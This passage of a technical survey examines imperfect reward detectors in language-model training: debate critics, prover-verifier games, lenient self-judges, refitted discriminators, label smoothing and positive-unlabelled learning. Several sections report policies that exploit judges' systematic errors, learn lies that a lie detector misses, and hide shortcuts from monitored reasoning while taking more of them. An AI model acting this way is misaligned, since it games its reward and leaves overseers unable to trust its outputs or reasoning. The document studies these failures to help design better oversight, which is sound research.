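In the three pairs that benefited, the critic was better than the judge at telling correct solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge working alone, and the judge did less checking once it had a critique to read. For gpt-oss-20B, the share of correct verdicts that involved such checking fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one. Five pairs are too few to tell whether the benefit came from the critic's advantage, the judge's checking or the models' general ability.

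The gains came mostly from accepting fewer wrong solutions. In the three successful pairs, the false acceptance rate fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while correct solutions were about as likely to pass as before. In the work of Wells and colleagues, by contrast, the critic mainly caused the judge to reject correct solutions. The incentives probably explain much of the difference. Elasky and colleagues let the critic agree with the solution and did not reward it for winning, whereas a critic in training receives more reward with every rejection. A critic that gives useful advice before training may therefore stop once training begins.

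Further rounds of argument did not measurably change the verdicts in these tests. Similarly, the earlier paper *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) found that training the debaters raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but the judge did almost as well when it read two opposing arguments written independently. Kenton and colleagues found that rebuttals helped only with the weakened judge, during training, when the critic had already learned to bluff.

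Arcadia Alignment used best-of-N selection to approximate training more closely. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each of 28 questions and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker judge scored every pair of solution and critique. Choosing the solutions with the highest scores imitates training the generator, and choosing the critiques that lower the score most imitates training the critic. On programming questions, selecting solutions by the judge's score without a critique reduced their accuracy. Adding a critique reversed this, but selecting the most damaging of ten critiques instead of a random one made no measurable difference.

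Kenton and colleagues, by contrast, found in preliminary runs that a frozen critic did no better than no critic, and they consider it essential to train both players. The choice of models may explain the disagreement, since a frozen critic helps only if it already knows more than the judge. Best-of-N also can't show whether the reward has flattened, because it uses only the order of the scores.

### Games in which the judge learns too

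Prover-verifier games are an older method related to debate with a frozen judge, but they train the judge as well. *Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (2021) proposed a game between a powerful but untrustworthy *prover*, which argues for an answer, and a limited *verifier*, which decides whether to believe it. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) applied this to language models and school mathematics in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*. They rewarded the prover in its helpful role for correct solutions that convinced the verifier, and in its sneaky role for wrong solutions that convinced it. After each round, they retrained the verifier on the new solutions, using the known answers.

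Their most effective reward was the verifier's raw score minus the batch average. Like the logit reward for discriminators, the raw score preserves differences between solutions that the verifier firmly rejects. But every solution that scored below average received the same penalty of −1, so the reward was still flat for that part of the batch.

The method made solutions easier for people to check but lowered accuracy to about 60%, from 80% for a model trained only for correctness. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, avoided this loss by training one model to solve the problems and then a second to rewrite its solutions so that a verifier can check them. The rewritten solutions were 56.9% accurate, compared with 57.0% for the originals and 22.3% for their version of the older method. They did not test whether people found the rewritten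 solutions easier to check.

Kirchner and colleagues also varied the size of the verifier. Training worked with verifiers that had used between about a thousandth and a sixtieth of the prover's computing power. With a ten-thousandth, training became unstable and produced weak provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard for people to follow, and the verifier did not become more robust from round to round. Poorly chosen training settings could explain both failures, but Kirchner and colleagues also suspect that a prover can predict the mistakes of a verifier very similar to itself, so it keeps finding wrong solutions that the verifier accepts.

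## What goes wrong when the detector is too weak or out of date

If a confident detector gives every draft nearly the same score, a developer may weaken it, for example by using a smaller model or training it less. The weaker detector accepts more drafts, so its scores vary enough for the policy to learn from them. But some of the additional drafts it accepts are bad, and training makes drafts like these more common. A similar problem arises when a developer keeps training the policy without updating the detector, because the detector then has to score kinds of output it never trained on.

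### Variation that doesn't track the truth

Suppose a judge accepts a share a of correct answers (the true-positive rate) and a share f of wrong answers (the false-positive rate, here called the *false acceptance rate*). A correct answer then earns an average reward of a, and a wrong one earns f. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, which removes the reward that both kinds of answer share and leaves correct answers with an average lead of a − f. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of imperfect verifiers, gives this difference as the factor that scales the useful signal.

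Reward variance can be high whatever the lead is. If half of the answers to a prompt are correct, a judge that accepts 90% of the correct answers and 10% of the wrong ones has a reward variance of 0.25. A judge that accepts half of each has the same variance, but the policy learns nothing about correctness from it. The variance is also 0.25 if the judge accepts 10% of the correct answers and 90% of the wrong ones, and the policy then learns to give wrong answers.

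### Random and systematic errors

Training can tolerate many errors if they are random, because correct answers still earn more on average as long as a is larger than f. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained small models to add and subtract decimals and corrupted the program that checked the answers. In some runs it accepted 20% or 50% of wrong answers at random, and in others it rejected the same shares of correct ones. Training took longer but ended at a similar accuracy.

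Systematic errors are more dangerous than random ones because the policy can learn to trigger them. Suppose 95% of a policy's wrong answers are of a kind the judge always rejects and 5% are of a kind it always accepts, so the false acceptance rate starts at 5%. Training rewards the second kind, and if the policy eventually makes only those mistakes, the rate reaches 100% even though the judge hasn't changed.

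Egashira and colleagues produced this effect with a checker that also accepted wrong answers close to the right one. By about step 50, it accepted nearly every wrong answer the policy wrote. The reward was flat again, this time because almost every answer earned a 1, and the policy stopped improving well below the accuracy of a normal run. In other runs, the checker accepted any output that contained a chosen keyword. One keyword led to a similar plateau, while another came with a habit that spoiled the policy's arithmetic, and accuracy fell almost to zero.

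The checker's initial error rate did not predict these outcomes. One pattern of errors made training collapse, while another with a strictly higher error rate only caused a plateau. Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) similarly found, in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*, that simulated monitors with random errors matched or beat real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

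Systematic false rejections did less harm than false acceptances in the arithmetic runs. When the checker rejected correct answers in a particular format, the policy dropped the format and kept learning. This difference may not hold everywhere, and a judge that rejects nearly everything still gives a flat reward. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), which tested model-based verifiers on code, says its results don't establish that false acceptances are inherently worse.

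### A model that judges its own answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, measured how far a policy can raise a judge's false acceptance rate. The model Qwen3-4B answered school mathematics problems and then judged its own answers without access to the correct ones. Zhou trained it with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other, and used answers the judge had accepted as the preferred ones. The model had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low and gave the judge many wrong answers to assess.

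| | Before training | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Answers that the judge accepts | 71.6% | 93.8% |
| Answers that are correct | 20.9% | 20.2% |
| Wrong answers that the judge accepts (f) | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Lead of correct answers (a − f) | 31.3 points | 5.9 points |

(The first two rows are averages over three runs after training, and the last two come from one of those runs.)

The judge already accepted about 96% of correct answers at the start, so with accuracy unchanged, its pass rate could rise substantially only if it accepted more wrong answers. These figures also imply that correctness explained little of the variation in the reward, accounting for about 8% of the variance in the judge's verdicts across all the test answers before training and less than 1% afterwards.

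The verdicts also became less varied. Zhou sampled four answers per training question and needed at least one accepted and one rejected answer to form a pair. If every answer had the average chance of passing, the judge would accept all four about 26% of the time before training and 77% afterwards. A lenient judge can therefore give varied verdicts at first but a nearly flat reward by the end.

In a control run, Zhou rewarded exact matches with the correct answer and kept everything else the same. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points and the gap between it and the judge's pass rate did not widen, so the judge's reward caused the inflation.

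The gap between pass rate and accuracy can't exceed the share of wrong answers. When Qwen models of various sizes reasoned before answering, they were right 76–88% of the time, and the gap after training was only about 9 to 12 percentage points. Zhou therefore estimates the risk in advance by multiplying the share of wrong answers by the judge's initial false acceptance rate.

A replication with a stricter judge fits this estimate. Llama-3.1-8B, acting as both policy and judge, at first accepted only 13% of its own wrong answers, and the gap between its pass rate and its accuracy grew less than Qwen's did. But the two models differ in other ways, and a judge that starts strict can become lenient. In one comparison of three Qwen judges, the 8-billion-parameter version was the strictest at first, accepting 44% of wrong answers, but the most lenient by the end, accepting 93%. Results also vary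 between runs. With Gemma-3-12B in both roles, the pass rate rose significantly in three of five runs.

Using several judges helped little. Zhou required judges from three model families to agree, and on average they still accepted 65% of the trained policy's wrong answers. When this joint verdict served as the reward, the share of wrong answers that passed rose from 41% to 73%.

A change in procedure worked much better. If the judge had to commit to its own answer before comparing it with the policy's, the false acceptance rate was 1.2%, compared with 71.9% when the instructions merely told it to recompute the answer. As a reward, a version in which the judge solved the problem without seeing the policy's answer accepted none of about 380 wrong answers. Accuracy still stayed flat, so few false acceptances do not guarantee that a policy will learn. The judge also has to be able to solve the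 problem. On programming tasks, committing first made a 1.7-billion-parameter judge slightly worse. (Adding a critic is another remedy, and it kept the judge's verdicts in line with the truth for longer in Kenton and colleagues' debate experiments.)

### Why the training record looks healthy

A developer who looked only at the judge's verdicts in Zhou's experiment would have concluded that training was going well. In *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026) study reinforcement learning with rewards from an automatic check (RLVR). They prove that if a fixed verifier never rejects a correct answer, no analysis of the prompts, outputs, verdicts and gradients can show whether the answers it accepted were right, because all of these would be the same either way.

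The reward can rise while correctness falls if the accepted answers get worse quickly enough. Suppose a verifier's acceptance rate goes from 70% to 90%, while the share of accepted answers that are wrong goes from 30% to 50%. Answers that are both accepted and correct then fall from 49% of the total to 45%.

Moya and colleagues conclude that developers need *audits*, which check some accepted answers against the truth. They used the audit results to correct the policy's updates, and in a language model this reversed a run in which the verifier's reward had been rising while correctness fell. Audits can be much less frequent than rewards, so they can use a method that would be impractical to run on every output.

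### Detectors that fall behind the policy

A detector can also go wrong because the policy's outputs have moved away from the data the detector was trained on. This happened with the frozen discriminator of Ye, Dong and colleagues, which the student learned to exploit by writing very long responses. The discriminator had trained on early outputs, which probably included few responses that long. The refitted version trained on such responses as soon as they appeared.

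Refitting did not entirely stop responses from getting longer. On the main test set, the 14-billion-parameter student's average response went from 322 tokens before training to 439 after, while GPT-5-Chat averaged 329. Ye, Dong and colleagues also considered response length when choosing which checkpoint to report. But the student's quality score rose from 50.0 to 52.1, and human raters preferred the trained models too, so the students learned much that was useful.

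Their other tests separate the effect of the discriminator being up to date from the effect of its size. When they skipped the discriminator's initial training and paired it with a 7-billion-parameter student already trained on GPT-5-Chat's responses, the student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, about the same as the 49.2 it got from imitating the responses alone. A discriminator that starts too far behind the student is therefore of little use, even if it is refitted later. Roughly doubling the discriminator's size also lowered scores, from 50.8 to 50.5 for the 7-billion-parameter student and from 48.9 to 47.8 for a 3-billion-parameter one.

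Reward models are usually refitted in rounds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. In each round, they collected preferences between the policy's current outputs, trained a new reward model on them and then trained the policy against it. The preferences came from a much larger reward model instead of human raters. Reward hacking decreased from round to round but never disappeared, and for most methods the gains became small after the third round.

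Reward models trained on preferences from all rounds did much better than those trained on only the latest round or a fixed-size sample from every round. One likely reason is that a reward model trained only on current outputs can stop recognizing earlier mistakes, so the policy can return to them. Wolf and colleagues also found that policies which had already exploited a reward model often failed to recover in later rounds. Restarting each round from the original policy was more reliable, though it gave up some earlier progress. Refitting the reward model therefore works best before the policy has gone far in the wrong direction.

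### Penalizing misbehaviour

Developers can also use a detector to lower the reward for bad behaviour, such as lying. A lie that the detector misses is then a false acceptance, and the damage depends on how much the policy gains by lying.

In *Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion*, Cundy and Gleave (2025) deliberately made undetected lies more rewarding than truthful answers. They built a dataset of about 65,000 questions, each with a truthful answer and one that contradicts information in the prompt. Their simulated preferences valued an undetected lie at 2, a truthful answer at 1 and a detected lie at −1. They trained a reward model on these preferences, then trained Llama-3.1-8B against it with GRPO. They also tried DPO, which here used only the fixed pairs in the dataset, not the policy's own outputs.

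| Training method | Lies that the detector caught when labelling | Lies among the trained policy's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, the policy's lying rose abruptly to more than 85% of answers once the detector caught fewer than about 70–75% of lies.

Random misses can't explain this. If the detector catches a share t of lies at random, a lie is worth 2(1 − t) − t = 2 − 3t on average. A truthful answer is worth 1, so lying is better only when t is below a third. At 57%, a lie would be worth about 0.3. The policy must therefore have moved towards lies that the detector tended to miss, much like the policies that exploited systematic errors in arithmetic. The policy had less opportunity to do this under DPO, because it never got feedback on its own lies.

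A penalty for drifting from the starting model helped when the detector was mediocre. At a detection rate of about 70%, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, but with a weak penalty, about 90% of answers were undetected lies. At a detection rate of about 90%, the penalty mattered much less. Letting the detector wrongly flag 1% of truthful answers instead of 0.1% was enough to raise the share of lies it caught from about 68% to 91%. The exact threshold probably depends on the data, since Cundy and Gleave tested one dataset with a clear definition of a lie.

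A penalty can also reduce the evidence of misbehaviour without reducing the misbehaviour. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the figures from the accompanying safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

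If the 26% reflects the number of shortcuts, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth. The run was small and not part of any production model. In a comparable run without the pressure on the reasoning, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant, which supports Google's view that the penalty caused the decline. The reward in the first run did vary between outputs, but this variation depended partly on what the model wrote about its shortcuts.

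### Which kinds of strength to keep

A developer who wants a more varied reward should avoid getting that variation from false acceptances. The relevant false acceptance rate is the one on the policy's current outputs, particularly the highest-scoring ones, because training makes these more common. A low rate on an old test set is weak evidence about the current rate. This is a reason to refit the detector on recent outputs, keep earlier failures in its training data and audit a sample of what it accepts.

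Extreme confidence provides no such protection. If a discriminator's logits for four drafts are −9, −8, −7 and −6, dividing them all by ten raises the probabilities from below 0.003 to between about 0.29 and 0.35. The drafts stay in the same order, so the policy gets a more varied reward without a new error to exploit.

It is also worth giving up accuracy that comes from irrelevant cues, even though the detector then scores lower on telling human text from model text. For example, Damani and colleagues used short descriptions that hide most of the information about a story's length. But a detector can't penalize what its input leaves out. It may not penalize the policy's stories if they grow to three times the normal length, so a developer who hides length from the detector needs a separate limit on it.

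## Label smoothing, noise and smoothness penalties

Dividing a trained discriminator's logits by ten lowers its confidence without changing how it ranks the drafts. Many developers instead try to keep the discriminator from becoming so confident during its own training. *Label smoothing* changes the training targets, for example to 0.9 for human texts and 0.1 for the policy's outputs instead of 1 and 0. Other methods add noise to the inputs, limit how steeply the score can change, or limit how much information about a text reaches the discriminator. Label smoothing only rescales the scores of an ideal discriminator, while the other methods change which differences between drafts its scores can reflect.

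### Smoothing both labels

Let the target be 1 − ε for human texts and ε for the policy's outputs. With ρ and π again standing for the probability of an output under the human source and under the policy, the contribution of each output to the discriminator's objective becomes

ρ [(1 − ε) log D + ε log(1 − D)] + π [ε log D + (1 − ε) log(1 − D)]

Setting the derivative to zero gives

D = ((1 − ε)ρ + επ) / (ρ + π) = ε + (1 − 2ε) D*

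where D* is the ideal score without smoothing. With ε = 0.1, every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. The order of the drafts stays the same, so smoothing adds no information about which draft is better.

Two drafts with D* values of 0.001 and 0.01 score 0.1008 and 0.108 after smoothing. If the reward is D, smoothing shrinks every gap by 20%, and standard GRPO cancels this reduction when it divides by the group's standard deviation. If the reward is the logit, the gap between these two drafts falls from 2.31 to 0.08.

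Smoothing can therefore undo the main benefit of the logit reward. In the earlier group of four drafts, with logits from −9 to −6, it shrinks the range of logits from 3 to about 0.02. Dividing by the standard deviation then gives nearly the same advantages as using D as the reward. A developer could in theory recover D* by subtracting ε from the smoothed score and dividing by 1 − 2ε, but an error of 0.001 in the smoothed score of 0.1008 could make the recovered probability negative.

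### Smoothing only the human label

In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) recommended *one-sided* smoothing for image generators, which smooths only the label for real images. With a target of 1 − α for the wanted source and 0 for the generator's output, the ideal score is (1 − α)D*. The table compares both versions for the same two drafts, with ε and α set to 0.1.

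| Smoothing | Scores of the two drafts | Gap in D | Gap in log D | Gap in the logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.001 and 0.01 | 0.0090 | 2.30 | 2.31 |
| Both labels | 0.1008 and 0.108 | 0.0072 | 0.07 | 0.08 |
| Human label only | 0.0009 and 0.009 | 0.0081 | 2.30 | 2.31 |

Salimans and colleagues objected to two-sided smoothing because it puts π in the numerator of the ideal score. Where real images are very rare and generated ones are common, the score settles near ε, and nothing pushes the generator to make bad images more realistic. The gradient of the replacement loss, −log D, is the slope of D divided by D. One-sided smoothing multiplies both by 1 − α, so the gradient doesn't change. Two-sided smoothing replaces a denominator near zero with one near 0.1, so the gradient almost vanishes for rejected images.

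*Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) reports a problem with two-sided smoothing for the original loss but not for −log D. But its analysis uses the gradient with respect to the discriminator's logit, so it leaves out how much the logit changes from one image to another. The logit changes very little between two images that the discriminator rejects.

The *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* makes the stronger claim that smoothing the label for generated images creates a peak in the score around the generator's common mistakes, which trains the generator to repeat them. This doesn't follow from the formula, because ε + (1 − 2ε)D* rises with D* when ε is below one half, so it can't have a peak where D* has none.

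For a language model, one-sided smoothing barely changes the rewards of rejected drafts. With log D as the reward, it only adds a constant, which cancels out within the group. Smoothing does limit the logits of accepted drafts to about 2.2, so a single draft that fools the discriminator is less likely to dominate a batch. The tutorial recommends smoothing for the similar purpose of controlling overly large generator gradients. For vanishing gradients, the tutorial recommends changing the generator's loss.

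*Deep Latent-Variable Models for Text Generation* (2022) describes another argument by Sønderby and colleagues, that one-sided smoothing doesn't solve the underlying problem because it penalizes all discriminators equally. When two sources don't overlap, many different discriminators separate them perfectly, and smoothing doesn't steer training toward one that ranks the generator's outputs well.

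### What smoothing can improve

Label smoothing doesn't change how an ideal discriminator ranks texts, so any benefit must come from less overfitting or steadier training. With ε = 0.1, the loss on a text is lowest at a logit of about 2.2 or −2.2, so a discriminator that already separates its training texts can't keep lowering its loss by making its logits more extreme.

A discriminator trained on smoothed labels can still memorize its training data. For the unrestricted discriminator in Sinn and Rawat's analysis, smoothing only changes the scores from 1 and 0 to 0.9 and 0.1, which leaves the reward just as flat. Training on smoothed labels also pulls a logit of −9 back up towards −2.2, which can erase real differences between drafts that are all far from human writing.

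*TAD*, the method for robot policies that uses the logit as its reward, also uses smoothing of 0.1. The policy has 7 billion parameters and controls a simulated robot arm that puts objects on a plate. The final discriminator compares the arm's joint positions with those in a fixed set of recordings from a teacher. The table shows the main steps in its development.

| Set-up | Discriminator's accuracy | Policy's success rate |
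|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 26.2% |
| 100 discriminator updates per step, no regularization | up to 0.998 | 25.4% |
| 8 updates per step, smoothing of 0.1 | 0.7–0.8 | about 26% |
| Joint positions only, logit reward, weight decay, recent batches kept for training | about 0.78 | 26.2% |
| Same discriminator recipe, policy learning rate 25 times higher | not reported | 68.8% |

Weakening the discriminator made it less saturated, but the policy improved only after its own learning rate went up. No run isolates smoothing, since each row changes several settings or keeps the smoothing fixed. The low learning rate could also have hidden a benefit in the earlier runs. (At an accuracy of about 0.78, few of the discriminator's logits are likely to be extreme, so compressing them probably costs this system little.)

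### Smoothed reward models

For reward models, there is a more direct test. Wang, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *GRAM*, used a language model that reads two responses and answers A or B. If A is the better response and z is the logit of A minus the logit of B, the smoothed loss is

−log σ(z) + εz

The first term is the ordinary Bradley–Terry loss, and the second penalizes large gaps. If the labels for a pair are consistent, the ordinary loss keeps falling as z grows. With ε = 0.1, the smoothed loss is lowest when σ(z) is 0.9, or z is about 2.2.

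GRAM also includes an earlier training stage, in which the model learns to write pairs of responses. In the 3-billion-parameter version, removing label smoothing lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 82.1% on the RewardBench benchmark, and from 70.6% to 68.4% on test pairs from the training dataset. For the 8-billion-parameter version, the best amount of smoothing was 0.1 on RewardBench but about 0.01 on the dataset's test pairs, and values above 0.1 lowered accuracy on both.

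These gains in accuracy don't establish that the reward became easier to learn from, because smoothing also discourages large gaps, which could lower the reward variance. However, Wang, Gan and colleagues also trained policies with PPO against several frozen reward models and used GPT-4 to compare the policies' responses with those of a baseline system.

| 8-billion-parameter reward model | RewardBench accuracy | Trained policy's win rate |
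|---|---|---|
| Generative model without smoothing | 80.0% | 6.75% |
| With smoothing of 0.1 | 80.7% | 8.82% |
| With frozen embeddings instead of smoothing | 82.6% | 8.01% |
| Full GRAM | 85.1% | 12.63% |

(The policy's win rate before PPO was 4.56%.)

The first two rows differ only in smoothing, and the smoothed model did better. On another benchmark, HHH-Alignment, it was slightly less accurate than the unsmoothed one, at 79.5% against 80.3%. The model with frozen embeddings was more accurate than the smoothed one on RewardBench but produced a weaker policy, so accuracy would have been a poor guide for choosing between them. The training also standardized each reward using the previous 1,000 scores, which would offset the effect if smoothing shrank the gaps generally. The win rates come without error margins, and the reward model stayed frozen, unlike a discriminator that developers keep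 refitting.

In *RRPO*, Wang, Gao and colleagues (2025) smoothed an emotion classifier used as the reward for a speech-generating language model. Smoothing alone raised the classifier's accuracy on three datasets, from 66.0% to 66.8%, from 50.9% to 51.4% and from 64.4% to 72.8%. For policy training, the classifier also had two other kinds of regularization. Listeners rated the resulting speech as more natural than speech from training with the original classifier, at 3.81 against 3.61 out of 5, but it is unknown how much smoothing contributed to that improvement.

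### Noise on the inputs

Arjovsky and Bottou proposed adding random noise to both real and generated images before they reach the discriminator. If the noise follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the ideal score is

D(x) = ρ_σ(x) / (ρ_σ(x) + π_σ(x))

where ρ_σ and π_σ are the two distributions after blurring by the noise. They now overlap everywhere, so perfect discrimination is impossible.

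Suppose there is only one real image, r, and one generated image, g. Without noise, g scores 0 however close it is to r. With noise, its logit is −‖g − r‖² / 2σ². If σ is 1, the logit is −4.5 at a distance of 3 and −0.5 at a distance of 1, so the score shows whether the generator is getting closer.

In the general case, Arjovsky and Bottou show that the generator's gradient pulls each image towards real images, with more weight on nearby ones, and away from other generated images. They also prove a bound on the *Wasserstein distance* W, the smallest average distance over which probability would have to move to turn one distribution into the other:

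W(ρ, π) ≤ 2√V + 2C √JSD(ρ_σ‖π_σ)

Here V is the variance of the noise and C is the diameter of a ball containing all the noisy images. If the noise is small and the generator makes the two noisy distributions match, the original distributions must also be close.

A token can't be changed slightly the way a pixel can, but a developer can add noise to the token embeddings or hide some tokens at random. Since a policy already gives every string some probability, the benefit comes more from lowering the KL divergence than from creating overlap. In the earlier example of a 1,000-token story, hiding 90% of the tokens changes the average logit from −10 to about −1 and the standard deviation from about 4.5 to 1.4, if the tokens are independent. This makes the drafts harder to tell apart, and each score depends partly on which tokens stay visible, though averaging over several random selections reduces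 that noise.

Distance is also a worse guide to quality in text. A proof with one wrong digit is very close to the correct proof but still wrong, and noise can hide the error.

In *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)*, Diwan, Urain and colleagues (2025) measured how discriminators behave when they reward simulated humanoids for moving like recorded people. They froze a walking policy at several points in training and retrained the discriminator against it, much as Arjovsky and Bottou had done with images. The discriminator's accuracy reached 100% within 75 iterations, and its slope and its scores for the policy's movements quickly fell to zero.

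In another test, they distorted the recorded movements by increasing amounts. The average score fell as the distortion grew, which is the right direction, but at every distance the scores varied widely compared with their average. (Some of this variation may come from differences between the movements themselves, so it isn't a pure measure of how uneven the score is.)

Their own method, NEAR, uses no discriminator. Before the policy is trained, a network learns from noisy copies of the recordings to estimate how close a movement is to the original data, and this estimate becomes the reward. With many recordings, NEAR performed about as well as the discriminator-based method, with an average pose error of 0.51 metres for both in walking and 0.62 against 0.65 in running. With only one recording, NEAR did worse, at 0.66 against 0.41 for one movement and 0.78 against 0.58 for another. Diwan and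 colleagues say it is still unclear why discriminators work as well as they do. They suggest that perfect discrimination may do less harm because the policy's outputs keep changing.

### Limits on how steeply scores change

A different approach is to limit the slope of the score. A function f is *K-Lipschitz* if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ K ‖x − x′‖

for every pair of inputs. A *Wasserstein critic*, which has nothing to do with the critic in a debate, is a detector without a sigmoid that maximizes its average score on real examples minus its average score on generated ones, under the constraint K = 1. The maximum equals the Wasserstein distance. With one real image and one generated image, the gap in score is simply the distance between them, and it doesn't level off when they are far apart. Label smoothing, by contrast, holds every rejected output at a logit of −2.2 or above, however bad it is.

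Developers usually enforce the limit in one of two ways. A *gradient penalty* adds

λ E[(‖∇f(x̂)‖ − 1)²]

to the detector's loss, where x̂ is typically a random point on the line between a real and a generated example. This controls the slope only approximately and only around the sampled points. *Spectral normalization* divides each weight matrix by its largest singular value, which is the most that the matrix can stretch any input. In a plain feed-forward network with common activation functions such as ReLU, this keeps the slope at or below 1 everywhere.

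Neither method carries over directly to text. The midpoint between two token sequences isn't a text, so a gradient penalty has to work on embeddings. Spectral normalization doesn't guarantee a slope limit in a transformer, because attention layers multiply functions of the input by each other. Inserting "not" can reverse a text's meaning but may barely move its embedding, in which case a detector with a strict slope limit can't give the two versions very different scores. A policy-gradient update doesn't use the detector's slope, so a smoother detector helps only if it ranks drafts better. A practical compromise is to put a small slope-limited network on top of a frozen language model's embedding of the whole text, though the network can then rank drafts only as well as that embedding allows.

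The largest comparison of these methods used simulated robots. In *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?*, Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks and compared seven ways to regularize the discriminator. Spectral normalization did best overall, with gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay only slightly behind. Dropout and weight decay are ordinary defences against overfitting and don't fix the slope at a particular value. On the four easiest tasks, regularization helped little or not at all.

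Regularization helped more when the demonstrations came from people instead of trained agents. Orsini and colleagues take this as a sign that a discriminator overfits more easily to human quirks. That would matter for human writing too. In the two tasks with human demonstrations, a positive-unlabelled loss did better than spectral normalization.

The seven methods did not include label smoothing. The closest was an entropy bonus, which rewards the discriminator for less confident scores, and it did worse than the leading four. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate. With the entropy bonus, or with no regularization, the discriminator's best learning rate was 100 to 300 times lower than the policy's. Spectral normalization, gradient penalties, dropout and weight decay were much less sensitive to the discriminator's learning rate. Like the entropy bonus, label smoothing changes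 only the loss, so it may also require training the discriminator slowly.

More recent robot studies add only weak evidence. *Model Predictive Adversarial Imitation Learning for Planning from Observation* (2025) reports that spectral normalization appeared to make training more stable, but did not test this rigorously. In *TAD*, adding a gradient penalty to a partly trained system barely changed the success rate, from 68.8% to 69.1%, and the share of attempts that still counted as successful at the end fell from 46.5% to 41.0%.

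### Information bottlenecks

An information bottleneck limits how much the discriminator can find out about each text. An encoder turns the text x into a noisy numerical code z, and the discriminator receives only the code. Training enforces

E[KL(E(z|x) ‖ r(z))] ≤ I_c

where E(z|x) is the distribution of codes for the text, r is a fixed reference distribution such as a standard bell curve, and I_c is the information budget in nats.

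The budget, I_c, limits how well the discriminator can tell human texts from policy texts. With equal numbers of each, the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their codes can't exceed I_c. A budget of 0.1 nats keeps the divergence well below its maximum of log 2 (about 0.69), so no discriminator using these codes can be more than about 72% accurate.

This method suits text better than image noise does, because the noise is added to a continuous code rather than to the words. But the encoder learns to keep whatever best separates the two sources within the budget, which may have nothing to do with quality. In the earlier example of 600-word human stories and 1,000-word policy stories, length alone provides about 0.34 nats, so a discriminator with a budget of 0.1 nats could use all of it on length.

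The short story descriptions that Damani and colleagues used also act as a bottleneck, but the researchers chose the headings, so most of the information that gets through is about the story itself. With a learned bottleneck, nobody chooses what kind of information gets through, so developers should first remove known shortcuts from the input.

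## Treating the model's outputs as unlabelled instead of bad

Even with shortcuts removed from its input, a discriminator is still trained to treat human texts as good and all policy outputs as bad, including outputs that are as good as the human texts. *Positive-unlabelled (PU) learning* drops the "bad" label and trains a classifier on known good examples and an unlabelled set that contains both good and bad ones. Label smoothing makes a discriminator less confident about every output, whereas PU learning assumes that a certain share of the outputs is good, without specifying which.

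### The labelling error

*Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2019) describes how the labelling error grows during training. At first, a robot learning a task fails nearly every time, so labelling all its attempts as bad is nearly correct. Later, many attempts succeed, and success no longer distinguishes them from an expert's. The discriminator can then lower its loss further only by using irrelevant cues, such as the lighting in the camera images. Successful and failed attempts share these cues, so all of them get low scores.

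The same can happen with text. Once some of the policy's stories are as good as the human ones, a discriminator can distinguish them only by features such as favourite words or formatting habits, and it may then reject the best drafts as firmly as the worst. *Reachability Weighted Offline Goal-conditioned Resampling* (2025), which uses PU learning to train agents from recorded data, describes this as a systematic bias against the good examples in the unlabelled set.

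### The PU loss

Suppose that a share η of the policy's outputs has the same distribution as human text, and the rest has some distribution ν of bad outputs:

π = ηρ + (1 − η)ν

The share η is the *class prior*. If a developer had labelled examples of bad outputs, the discriminator's loss would be

η E_ρ[−log D] + (1 − η) E_ν[−log(1 − D)]

Nobody has labelled the bad outputs, but the first equation gives (1 − η)ν = π − ηρ. The second term of the loss therefore equals

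E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E_ρ[−log(1 − D)]

Treating policy outputs as unlabelled requires only those outputs and human texts. The method first counts every output as bad, then uses the human texts to estimate the loss that the good outputs contributed, and subtracts it.

This estimate can be negative, which is impossible for the true loss on bad outputs. Suppose η is 0.3 and the discriminator gives every human text in its training sample 0.99 and every policy output 0.01. The average loss from treating a text as bad is then 0.01 for policy outputs and 4.61 for human texts, so the estimate is 0.01 − 0.3 × 4.61, or about −1.37. More extreme scores lower it without limit. Minimising the loss therefore pushes the discriminator to separate the two samples perfectly, which is the overfitting that PU learning should prevent.

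Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, demonstrated this with a network that learned to tell even from odd handwritten digits and had far more parameters than labelled examples. Its training loss became negative while its error on new digits rose. They solved the problem by replacing the estimate with zero whenever it is negative:

PU loss = η E_ρ[−log D] + max(0, E_π[−log(1 − D)] − η E_ρ[−log(1 − D)])

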